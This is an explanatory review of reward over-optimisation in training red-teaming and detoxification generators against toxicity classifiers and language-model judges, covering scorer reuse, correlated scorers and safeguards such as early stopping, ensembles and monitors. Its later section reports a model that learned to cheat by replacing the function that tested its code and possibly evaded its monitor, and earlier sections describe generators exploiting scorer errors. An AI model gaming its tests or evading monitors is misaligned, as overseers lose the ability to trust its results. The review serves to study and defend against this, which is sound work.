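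A side-by-side comparison also favoured the detoxifier trained on human data, in 51% to 62% of the cases that weren't ties, though at 51% the two detoxifiers were practically level. The paper calls this a human evaluation, but the judge was GPT-4.1.

These models weren't trained on any toxicity score, so a reward can't have caused the repetition. In other models, safety training may be a cause. When Li and colleagues added toxic examples written by GPT-4.1 to one dataset, BERT's F1 for hateful text fell from 34.6 to 26.0. They suspect that GPT-4.1 wrote diluted examples because its developers had trained it to avoid toxic language.

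Instructions also affect how varied the harmful output is. Lee and colleagues compared comments written with and without an invented user profile and a stated way of being harmful. For abusive comments, these additions increased a Llama model's vocabulary from 2,057 words to 3,406 and spread its comments more evenly over types of harm. GPT-4o's vocabulary rose from 152 words to 2,152, mostly because it had often refused without them. Neither model received further training. To attribute narrow output to a scorer, researchers therefore need to compare it with what the same generator wrote under the same instructions before training with that scorer.

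## Can the judge that supplied the reward also judge the result?

Grading a generator with the scorer that supplied its reward can show whether training raised its scores, but not whether its texts deserve them. Training steers the generator towards texts that the scorer overrates. The same scorer overrates those texts again when it grades the finished generator, so its errors are counted as improvement.

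Suppose a team wants abusive examples for training a detector, and a toxicity classifier, A, supplies the reward. After training, the generator writes 1,000 texts and A flags all of them, but only 200 are abusive. The success rate measured with A is 100%, when the real rate is 20%. Testing the generator on new prompts doesn't help if A still scores the texts, because it will make the same mistakes.

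### Who graded what

Most of the main studies had little outside check on the final score. In the table, a scorer counts as part of the reward if the researchers used it for training, filtering or steering the output.

| Study | Scorer behind the reward | Scorer of the result | Human ratings of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Hate-speech classifier | Same classifier, with some comparisons against others | None in the main text |
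| *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* | Hate-speech classifier or Llama Guard, depending on the target | Same classifier as in the reward | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Perspective | Perspective | None for this experiment |
| Fang and colleagues | Reward model trained on rankings by Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | Small expert panel, no figures |
| Casper and colleagues, toxic text | Five classifiers trained on another classifier's labels | The classifier that supplied the labels | None |
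| Casper and colleagues, false claims | Five classifiers trained on human labels | The same five classifiers | None for the final text |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | Perspective | Perspective and Detoxify | None |
| Faal and colleagues | Their own classifier | Perspective | None |
| Yu and colleagues | Their own classifier | A different classifier | None |
| Welbl and colleagues | Perspective and their own classifier | Perspective | 300 texts per version |

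Only Welbl and colleagues published figures for how toxic people found the finished output, and they didn't use reinforcement learning.

Reusing the training classifier as the judge distorts a comparison less when every method trained on it. Hong and colleagues compared three kinds of reinforcement learning this way, so none had the advantage of being graded by a scorer that only it had trained on. The method that explores most widely may still find more of the classifier's mistakes. They also compared generators that they had only prompted, which had no chance to learn what the classifier overrates.

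Hong and colleagues reported their results at a range of thresholds, from lenient to strict. A strict threshold removes borderline cases but keeps mistakes that received high scores. The paper's main text includes four harmless-looking Llama 2 replies, all of which politely tell the user that something is wrong with the question. They scored 94%, 88%, 85% and 51%, so a threshold of 80% would still count three of them as toxic.

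The paper attributes those four scores to a classifier trained on ToxiGen, a machine-generated hate-speech dataset, but names Vidgen and colleagues' classifier for its general measurements. As described earlier, the latter gave high scores to polite refusals. The two classifiers were trained on different data but made similar mistakes, so one may not catch the other's errors.

### One classifier from start to finish

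In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, whenever the target was a safety-trained model, Llama Guard supplied the reward, selected the prompts for the second stage of training and measured how often the finished prompts worked. It was also used to evaluate the defence, in which the target model learned to refuse the full method's prompts. The share of those prompts that worked fell from 85% to under 4%.

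Scoring errors are unlikely to explain a drop that large, since most of it presumably came from replies turning into refusals, and Llama Guard scored the published refusals close to 0. But the final test didn't count any harm that Llama Guard misses. The generator also got no reward for drawing out such harm, so the target model wasn't trained to refuse it.

The researchers also suggest defending a model against their prompts by filtering its replies with the classifier used to train the generator. This filter would catch every reply in a test built from the generator's successes, because a prompt counts as a success only if that classifier flags the reply. The test would omit toxic replies that the classifier misses, and the filter would let them through.

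Casper and colleagues use this to object to much of automated red-teaming. They argue that a team that already has a classifier that recognises a model's failures could use it to filter the training data or the output, and would learn little from the search. Hong and colleagues answer that filtering takes a lot of computation, because the model may have to write several replies before one passes, and sometimes none will. A search can therefore still be useful when the team already has a classifier. But both arguments depend on the classifier being right about the failures it flags.

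### The judge that ranked the training data

In Fang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 70B ranked the answers used to train the reward model and then scored the results. Its judgments also made up a third of the diversity score.

This arrangement can reveal where the reward model failed to match the judge's rankings, but not where those rankings were wrong, because they would have passed the judge's preference on to the reward model and then to the generator. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's biases and blind spots may have spread into the generated text.

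Some of their results depend on the judge more than others. In the category of legal and ethical harm, toxicity rose from about 1.85 to 3.28 on a 1-to-5 scale. The untrained model often refused while the trained one complied, a difference most competent judges would detect. The gain in coherence from limiting the reward model's confidence is smaller, at 0.42 points, and both versions being compared comply, so a judge's stylistic preference could account for it.

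The expert panel could have settled such doubts, but the paper doesn't give the number of experts, the number of texts or how well the experts agreed. The experts could also skip any text that made them uncomfortable. That was a reasonable protection, but it means the most extreme outputs may have received the fewest ratings.

### Second scorers that repeat the first one's mistakes

Adding a second scorer helps only if it gets the right answer where the first one was wrong. In the example with 1,000 texts, suppose scorer B catches 90% of the abusive ones. The share of texts that B flags is

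flagged = *t* × 0.9 + (1 − *t*) × *f*

where *t* is the share that are really abusive (0.2 in the example) and *f* is the share of A's false alarms that B repeats.

| How B relates to A | A's false alarms that B repeats | Texts that B flags |
|---|---|---|
| Different training data and labels | 5% | 22% |
| Some of the same labels | 50% | 58% |
| Trained to copy A | 90% | 90% |

All three versions of B could have the same accuracy on ordinary comments, because A's false alarms may be rare there. A published accuracy figure therefore doesn't show how useful a scorer will be as a check.

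A team also can't work out the share of abusive texts from B's result without knowing *f*. If B flags 58% of the texts and repeats half of A's false alarms, 20% of the texts are abusive. If B repeats only 5% of the false alarms, about 62% of the texts are abusive. People have to read some of the texts to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

Casper and colleagues' experiment on toxic text falls in the middle of the table. A classifier standing in for people labeled the reward classifiers' training data and also graded the target model's completions. The reward classifiers matched its labels on more than 99% of the non-toxic validation sentences but only 76% of the toxic ones. Its grades could therefore reveal a generator exploiting something that the reward classifiers had learned badly.

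Mistakes in the labels would go unnoticed. If the stand-in labels harmless mentions of gay people as toxic, the reward classifiers learn to do the same. The generator then gets a higher reward for steering towards the subject, and the stand-in counts the results as toxic. The trained generators did write prompts about gay people, among other sensitive subjects. Such errors can't explain all of the 31% that the stand-in flagged, because the published completions include plenty of real abuse, but the figure doesn't show how much the errors added.

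### A family of toxicity scorers

Several supposedly separate toxicity scorers come from Jigsaw's data. Casper and colleagues cite Jigsaw's toxic-comment competition as a source for their stand-in classifier. Detoxify, which Saglam and Kalogerias used to check scores from Perspective, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity along with the data.

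According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author" and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Perspective has the same weaknesses. A generator that lowers its Perspective score by avoiding swear words and mentions of minorities would probably lower its Detoxify score too, even if its text were just as unkind.

TIDE's lead over RAD, the rival method, on GPT-2 Large almost vanished when Saglam and Kalogerias switched from Perspective to Detoxify. A scorer related to the reward scorer can therefore expose some over-optimisation. Disagreement between the two is better evidence than agreement, because agreement may come from their shared data.

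Benchmarks can have the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues found 83 papers that treated Perspective mainly as a system to test. They point out that toxicity benchmarks usually take their labels from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's own training data. A high score therefore shows that a classifier follows the scheme, but not that the scheme is good.

They describe a larger loop across the field, in which researchers train models on Perspective scores and then use Perspective to evaluate those models. Another 29 papers used the service to filter language models' training data. If the filter removes harmless text in a minority dialect, the model writes less of it, which improves the model's Perspective score.

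This account of how errors could persist for years is plausible, and Welbl and colleagues' experiments support the part about filtering. The size of the overall effect is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues say their claims about the loop rest on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers, and they leave measurement to later work.

### Would a language model judge better?

A large language model can follow a conversation, apply written instructions and explain its verdict, while small classifiers usually score a sentence on its own. Small classifiers can easily misjudge a comment such as "nobody should tell our neighbours that they don't belong here", which repeats a hostile idea to reject it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective labels such replies to hate as hateful and flags slurs that a group has reclaimed.

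Perspective has other limits that a language model might avoid. It scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation doesn't mention, so it can pass a long reply without scoring most of it. In one comparison that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Researchers also compared Perspective with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Even at the best threshold, its F1 was only 0.33 out of 1, although the service wasn't designed to measure political incivility.

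The scorer swap in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, described earlier, gives direct but slight evidence for the larger models. Llama Guard, itself a fine-tuned language model, recognised the refusals that the hate-speech classifier had flagged.

But a judge that reads context well may still disagree with people. The table compares ChatGPT's labels with people's for the 20,000 statements that Casper and colleagues collected. Each cell gives a share of all the statements.

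| Human label | ChatGPT: true | ChatGPT: false | ChatGPT: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 38% | 6% | 17% |
| False | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| Neither | 5% | 2% | 10% |

The 54% agreement reported earlier is the sum of the diagonal. Some of it would occur by chance, because both often chose "true". People chose the three labels 60%, 22% and 18% of the time, and ChatGPT chose them 48%, 14% and 38% of the time. Two labellers who picked at random with those frequencies would agree on 0.60 × 0.48 + 0.22 × 0.14 + 0.18 × 0.38, or about 39% of the statements. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

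κ = (0.54 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.25

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be no better than chance.

ChatGPT and people agreed least on false statements, which the experiment was meant to find. ChatGPT labelled as false only about 27% of the statements that people called false. Of the statements it labelled false, people agreed on about 43%. ChatGPT made these errors before any generator had trained on its labels.

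However, the two people who rated each statement agreed only 60.5% of the time. In another 27.7% of cases, one chose "neither" and the other chose true or false, and in 11.7% one chose true and the other false. This makes ChatGPT's 54% look less poor, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because ChatGPT's labels were compared with a merged verdict from both raters.

The experiment also concerns truth rather than toxicity, and it used ChatGPT-3.5-turbo in 2023. A current model would probably agree with people more often, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to today's judges. But a team still has to measure agreement on the kind of text it is looking for, because good overall agreement can hide poor agreement on a rare category.

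If 5% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, a judge that calls every reply harmless agrees with people 95% of the time but misses every harmful one. Cohen's kappa for this judge is 0, because kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and a judge that always says "harmless" would agree with people 95% of the time by chance.

Work from 2026 suggests that newer judges still need checking. As described earlier, Liu, Kemik and colleagues found by reading the outputs that their judge could credit a generator with the wrong fault. A more capable judge should make fewer such mistakes on ordinary text. But if it also supplies the reward, training will select for the mistakes it still makes, and the judge will count them as successes when it grades the result.

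A judge's judgments also depend on its instructions. Hartmann and colleagues note that models such as Llama Guard let whoever writes the prompt define harm, which is an important decision. Two teams can use the same model with different prompts and get different results. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the settings and system prompt of any language model they use to judge toxicity.

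### When the scorer changes

The scorer can also change between measurements. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded language change. But users couldn't stay on an older version, and there was no public log of changes. Jigsaw announced updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce every one.

In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring the unchanged text of RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of sentence openings. According to Hartmann and colleagues' summary, the newer version relabelled about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, which implies an original total of about 20,000.

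Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity part of HELM, a large benchmark for comparing language models. A uniform shift in scores would not have changed the ranking, so the update must have changed some models' scores more than others'.

Updating the scorer can make a weak method look like an improvement. Suppose the old version found that an earlier detoxification system produced toxic text for 40% of prompts, but the new version would find only 20% for the same texts. A new system gets 25% on the new version. A paper that compares this with the published 40% will report an improvement of 15 percentage points, although the new system is 5 points worse when the new version scores both.

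A fair comparison needs every system's output scored at about the same time. This also applies to comparisons across papers, including those in the table above. Wu and colleagues, Welbl and colleagues, and Saglam and Kalogerias all reported Perspective scores, but they collected them years apart. Their prompts and models also differed, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between their figures comes from the scorer.

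### The closure of Perspective

Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw set February 2026 as the cut-off for new access and larger quotas. In October 2026, only teams that already have access can still finish their measurements, and they must stay within their existing quotas. Jigsaw says that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool like Perspective, and it won't directly help users move to another service.

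Because of Perspective's closure, other researchers can't repeat the training of generators that used its scores, or score new output from them on the original scale. They can still have people or other classifiers rate any text the original teams published, which might teach them more than another Perspective score would.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The archive holds record identifiers and scores but not the texts, so users must fetch those from the original datasets, and some may have disappeared. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on existing text, but not to score what a generator writes later.

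A team could train a substitute for Perspective on the archived scores and use it to continue an old series of measurements. It would be a poor independent check, though, because it would repeat many of Perspective's errors, like the scorer in the last row of the earlier table. Hartmann and colleagues want their archive used only as a historical reference. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or well-calibrated classifiers with public weights, reported alongside human labels.

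None of the existing replacements for Perspective meets every requirement. OpenAI's moderation service is also free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories, but the model name its users call always points to the latest version, so scores could change without notice, as Perspective's did. Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. A team can download Llama Guard and keep using the same copy, which removes the risk of a silent update if the team also records the prompt.

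## Which safeguards reduce the gaming, and by how much?

Several safeguards reduce the gaming, but no tested method stops it completely. A team can stop training early, combine several scorers, limit the reward for a high score, make the scorer harder to fool, or act on outputs that look like cheating. Most of the measurements come from reward models for helpful answers, summaries or code, so the gains may differ for toxicity classifiers.

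### Stopping early

A team can save copies of the generator during training, have a held-out judge grade each one, and keep the copy with the highest grade. In a made-up example, a generator is learning to rewrite rude sentences politely, and the judge marks 200 rewrites from each copy as acceptable or not.

| Training step | Average training score | Acceptable to the held-out judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
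| 0 | 0.62 | 55 |
| 500 | 0.78 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 71 |
| 1,500 | 0.92 | 69 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 61 |
| 2,500 | 0.97 | 48 |

The training score rises throughout, but the rewrites are best at step 1,000 and end up worse than before training. A team that checked only at the start and at step 2,000 would see an improvement from 55% to 61% and keep training. Frequent checks can pick up noise, though. With 200 rewrites, the standard error at 71% is about 3 percentage points, so the dip to 69% could be chance unless the next check confirms the decline.

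*EvalStop* (2026) measured how much computing early stopping saves. Checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1% because it detected the decline too late. The experimenters set the share of runs that would hack their reward, so real savings will depend on how common hacking is. A crude rule that stopped every run was 57% precise only because about that share of the runs were hacking.

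A team can also hold the training score at the level where quality peaked (0.87 in the table) instead of stopping. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find that level. The team trains several generators without a KL penalty, compares their training scores with a gold model's scores, and takes the most cautious turning point. This works only if the team has a judge good enough to serve as the gold model.

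Another method flags outputs unlike those the generator wrote before this training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that compresses each text into numbers meant to keep only what matters to human preferences. They used these numbers to measure how far each new text was from the original model's texts, allowing for how widely those texts were spread. The method flags a text if, under a bell-curve assumption, fewer than 1% of the original texts would be at least that far away. If the flagged share climbs well above 1%, the team can stop training. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers.

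An outlier can also be a good text of a new kind, and some exploits look ordinary. The near-copy in the earlier example, whose abuse the scorer missed, is an everyday rude sentence, so this method could easily let it through.

Early stopping can't remove exploits that the generator learned before the peak. The held-out judge's score for the chosen copy will also be slightly too high, because the team picked the copy with the highest score. The final test therefore needs human readers or another judge.

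### Several scorers at once

A mistake by one scorer matters less if others get the same text right. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three ways of combining several reward models. They used the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean − λ × variance

Suppose five classifiers rate three rewrites for non-toxicity, and λ is 0.5.

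| Rewrite | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rewrite | 0.80, 0.82, 0.78, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.78 | 0.800 |
| Abuse that one classifier catches | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 | 0.820 | 0.30 | 0.786 |
| Abuse that all five miss | 0.93, 0.93, 0.93, 0.93, 0.93 | 0.930 | 0.93 | 0.930 |

The abuse that one classifier catches gets a higher reward than the honest rewrite under the average, but a lower one under the other two rules. Under all three, the abuse that every classifier misses gets the highest reward.

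Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data from different random seeds.

Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score under best-of-*n* sampling by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the models' scores still led to over-optimisation, but using the lowest score or penalising disagreement did not, even when the generator wrote 12,500 answers per prompt.

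With PPO, those two rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5 times when the generator trained on their average, but only about 20% when it trained with the disagreement penalty. This suggests that the generator trained on the average was exploiting errors that only some of the models made.

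Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human-labelled preferences. They trained a language model, T5, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. For any one task and size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But two reward models from different original training runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

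Ensembles of reward models helped more when their members differed more. In a summarisation task, best-of-*n* sampling with a single reward model beat the starting generator 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences as the reward models. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and one whose members also differed in their original training reached 90%. In the reinforcement learning runs, evaluation with a separate judge not trained on those preferences showed more reward hacking than evaluation with the T5 judge.

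Eisenstein and colleagues found five exploits that the ensembles didn't prevent. When they trained a chatbot to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them.

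These exploits survived because all the reward models had learned the same associations. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the scores within an ensemble differ usefully on borderline texts, but the models can all make the same confident error on text far from their training data, which reinforcement learning tends to produce.

Of their scorers, the one for factual accuracy is most like a toxicity classifier, since it was also trained on labels for individual texts rather than on comparisons. Ensembles helped relatively little with that scorer, probably because every member rewarded short output. A toxicity ensemble could have the same weakness if all its members scored text as more toxic for containing swear words or mentioning minorities, as Perspective and Detoxify both tend to do.

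Taking the lowest non-toxicity score could even make the identity bias worse in polite rewriting, because a false alarm from any one classifier would lower the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found this rule generally worse than the alternatives, though it did slightly better than averaging the scores with smaller reward models on the summarisation task.

Running several large scorers also takes a lot of computing. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, such as giving one network several scoring layers or averaging the parameters of several reward models. However, sharing most of a network may reduce the variety that makes an ensemble useful.

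### Thresholds instead of maximum toxicity

In red-teaming, a team can require replies to be toxic enough and then reward variety, instead of rewarding the highest possible toxicity score. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, set thresholds for the toxicity of the replies and for how readable the prompts are. Ignoring readability and some smaller terms, the training signal is

reward = novelty + λ × (toxicity − threshold)

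During training, the method raises λ, the weight on toxicity, when average toxicity is below the threshold and lowers it towards zero when toxicity is above the threshold. Suppose one prompt has a toxicity of 0.96 and a novelty of 0.30, and another has 0.83 and 0.40. Adding the two scores puts the more toxic prompt ahead, with 1.26 against 1.23. Once λ has fallen to zero, only novelty counts, so the second prompt ranks higher. Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference between such toxicity scores hardly matters for red-teaming, and that people might even rank the replies to the two prompts in the opposite order.

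Zhao and colleagues' novelty reward also differs from Hong and colleagues' in that it compares a prompt's embedding only with its 16 nearest neighbours, rather than with all earlier prompts. Suppose the generator finds an odd prompt whose cosine with each of 10,000 earlier prompts is 0.10, then repeats it 16 times. Its average similarity to the whole history rises only to about 0.101, so it still counts as novel under Hong and colleagues' reward, but its similarity to its 16 nearest neighbours is 1.

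The table gives averages over three runs against a small GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions. Higher variety scores mean more varied prompts. The wording score comes from self-BLEU and the meaning score from the distance between embeddings.

| Training method | Successful prompts (%) | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity with no novelty reward | 88.5 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
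| Hong and colleagues' reward | 86.8 | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9 | 0.746 | 0.378 |
| Hong and colleagues' reward, less weight on toxicity | 69.2 | 0.802 | 0.363 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6 | 0.834 | 0.391 |
| Hong and colleagues' reward, least weight on toxicity | 44.4 | 0.829 | 0.355 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5 | 0.843 | 0.402 |

DiveR-CT produced more varied prompts at similar success rates, although some differences are within the margin of error. Not all of the added variety came from the thresholds. When Zhao and colleagues added the nearest-neighbour comparison to the older method, its variety of meaning rose from 0.355 to 0.387, about two thirds of the way to DiveR-CT's 0.402. Replacing a reward for readable prompts with a threshold made little measurable difference.

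The threshold also gives the team more predictable control. The older method's success rate dropped sharply at its usual settings against two safety-trained Llama models. DiveR-CT, by contrast, could raise the weight on toxicity until average toxicity reached the chosen level.

Some incentive for extreme scores remains because the threshold applies to the average score. A reply that scores 0.99 can offset a harmless one, so the generator can meet a threshold of 0.7 with a mixture of very high and very low scores. The success rates in the table are close to the thresholds, as one would expect from such a mixture. Replies that the classifier wrongly flags also still count towards the average.

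Zhao and colleagues rescored the prompts with a second classifier that hadn't supplied the reward. At similar scores on the training classifier, DiveR-CT did better on the second classifier than the other methods, and the method that only maximised toxicity did much worse. This fits their claim that thresholds reduce over-optimisation. However, the second classifier's name, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, suggests that it was built for Danish, in which case its scores for English text are doubtful.

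### Training the scorer to resist tricks

A team can also show the scorer altered texts during its own training and teach it not to overrate them. Vidgen and colleagues did a version of this by hand when their annotators wrote texts to fool the current classifier. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, automated the process. Their main addition to the training loss is

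penalty = *w* × max(0, score of altered text − score of original)²

If an alteration that should not raise the score raises it from 0.20 to 0.50, the penalty is 0.09*w*. If the score stays the same or falls, there is no penalty. The researchers combined this penalty with small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the scorer.

The tests covered reward models, as well as retrieval models that compare texts by the cosine of their embeddings, like the similarity scorers described earlier. The figures show how often each attack raised a score enough to count as a success.

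| Attack | Reward model, before (%) | Reward model, after (%) | Embedding model, before (%) | Embedding model, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93.3 | 62.7 | 99.7 | 93.5 |
| Swaps chosen using the scorer's internals | 95.3 | 64.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Plausible swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3 | 97.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Adding an unrelated sentence | 2.3 | 0.03 | 31.2 | 10.4 |

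The rates are high partly because the search could edit each text for up to 512 rounds. The trained reward model also took longer to fool. For simple changes, the average rose from 98 rounds to 276, counting each failure as 512. Success meant different things for the two kinds of model, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

Defences against one attack often didn't help against another. Training the embedding model only on added sentences cut that attack's success rate to 10.2%, but the other three attacks worked almost as often as before. Tamber and colleagues stress that no method gave perfect protection. They also tested only alterations that raise a score, so their results may not apply to a red-teaming generator that pads its prompts to lower a similarity score.

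Training on the altered texts had little effect on ordinary accuracy. The reward model's average accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 63.3% to 62.9%, and the embedding model's average score on search tasks rose from 57.0 to 57.7. Generating the altered texts takes extra computing, and training too hard on them can hurt performance. At the strongest setting, a reward model had a worse loss on ordinary data than it did without this training.

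Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama models with the sturdier reward models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a language model acting as judge preferred the outputs of the model trained this way in 46.3% of comparisons and those of a version trained with an ordinary reward model in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The generators trained with the sturdier reward models also drifted less from the original model. These gains are modest, and the researchers reported no human ratings of the generators and tested no toxicity classifiers.

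### Penalise or discard?

If a monitor flags an output as reward hacking, the team can subtract a penalty from its reward or leave the output out of training. A 2025 benchmark compared these two safeguards using Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as it learned to solve programming problems. The model could cheat by replacing the function that tested its code. Before training, it tried to do this or succeeded in 0.09% of cases. After 200 steps of GRPO without a safeguard, it cheated on about 79% of the evaluation problems.

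With a perfect monitor, penalties kept cheating near 0% and discarding kept it to 0.9%. Both versions solved at least as many problems as a model trained without the loophole. Discarding worked slightly less well because some correct answers also replaced the test function. Those answers stayed in the training data and were rewarded, so the model kept replacing the function.

The gap between penalizing and discarding flagged answers was wider with weaker monitors. A language model that judged the answers was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalizing the answers it flagged still gave protection, while discarding them let cheating take hold in two of three runs. Both methods made the trained model worse at programming because the monitor also flagged many honest answers. Across all the monitors, discarding harmed programming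 performance slightly less than penalties did at the same monitor accuracy.

A penalty must be large enough to make up for the cheats the monitor misses. In the benchmark, a solution that passed earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for correct formatting, and the penalty was also 3 points. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats, a cheat earns 0.5 points nine times in ten and 3.5 points once in ten, which averages 0.8. An honest failed attempt earns 0.5, so cheating still scores higher on average. Ignoring false alarms, the penalty would have to exceed 3/0.9, or about 3.33 points, to remove the advantage. One of the three penalty runs with a 90% accurate monitor ended with a high rate of cheating.

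Some models may have learned to evade detection by exploiting the monitor, but there were too few runs to establish this. Where cheating became common, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one run, the answers became unusually long, and the language-model judge was less accurate on long answers.

The preference for penalties may not transfer to toxicity scores. In programming, the researchers could run the real tests to determine which answers involved cheating. Toxicity has no equivalent test, and a monitor would usually be another toxicity judge that could share the scorer's errors. False alarms could also do more harm. If the monitor often flags harmless text about minorities, penalizing that text trains the generator to avoid the subject, while discarding it only removes those examples from training.

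### How many texts should people read?

People can estimate how many of a scorer's high scores are false alarms by reading a random sample of the top-scoring texts. The sample size for a margin of error *m* at 95% confidence is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the share of false alarms. The worst case is *p* = 0.5, because that share is the hardest to pin down. For a margin of ten percentage points, *n* = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. If three people each read all 96 texts at one minute per text, the work takes them just under five hours in total.

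Suppose they decide that 24 of the 96 texts are harmless. The estimated false-alarm share is then 25%, with a range of roughly 16% to 34%. Narrowing the margin of error to five points would require about 384 texts. To estimate within ten points how much the share changed during training, a team needs about 192 texts from before training and another 192 from after.

The formula assumes that the texts are a random sample and that the readers' verdicts are right. When readers disagree, as Welbl and colleagues' annotators often did, a larger sample won't settle what counts as toxic. The formula also doesn't measure variety. If a generator repeats one prompt, 96 readings can give an accurate false-alarm rate while covering only one fault.

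Reading texts with high toxicity scores can't reveal abuse that the classifier missed, so a team also needs to sample the low-scoring ones. Finding rare abuse requires a larger sample. If 1% of supposedly clean texts are abusive, a sample of 96 has a 38% chance of containing none of them.

### What to check in a paper that reports high scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. For toxicity and similarity scores, a reader can look for the following:

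- A judge that had no part in the reward, with different training data and labels.
- Human ratings of the finished output, with the number of texts, how the team chose them, how many people read each one, and how often they agreed.
- Scores from before and after training, using the same prompts, the same version of the judge and the same threshold.
- The held-out score throughout training, and an explanation of how the team picked the final version.
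- Scores for an unchanged copy of the input and for one bland sentence used as the answer to everything. If either does well, the measure can't establish that a rewriting system works.
- Randomly chosen outputs, including failures, and a count of the different faults or subjects they cover.
- For a system meant to reduce toxicity, results on harmless text about minority groups and in their dialects.
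- Several training runs with the spread between them. In the programming benchmark, the same safeguard could work in one run and fail in another.
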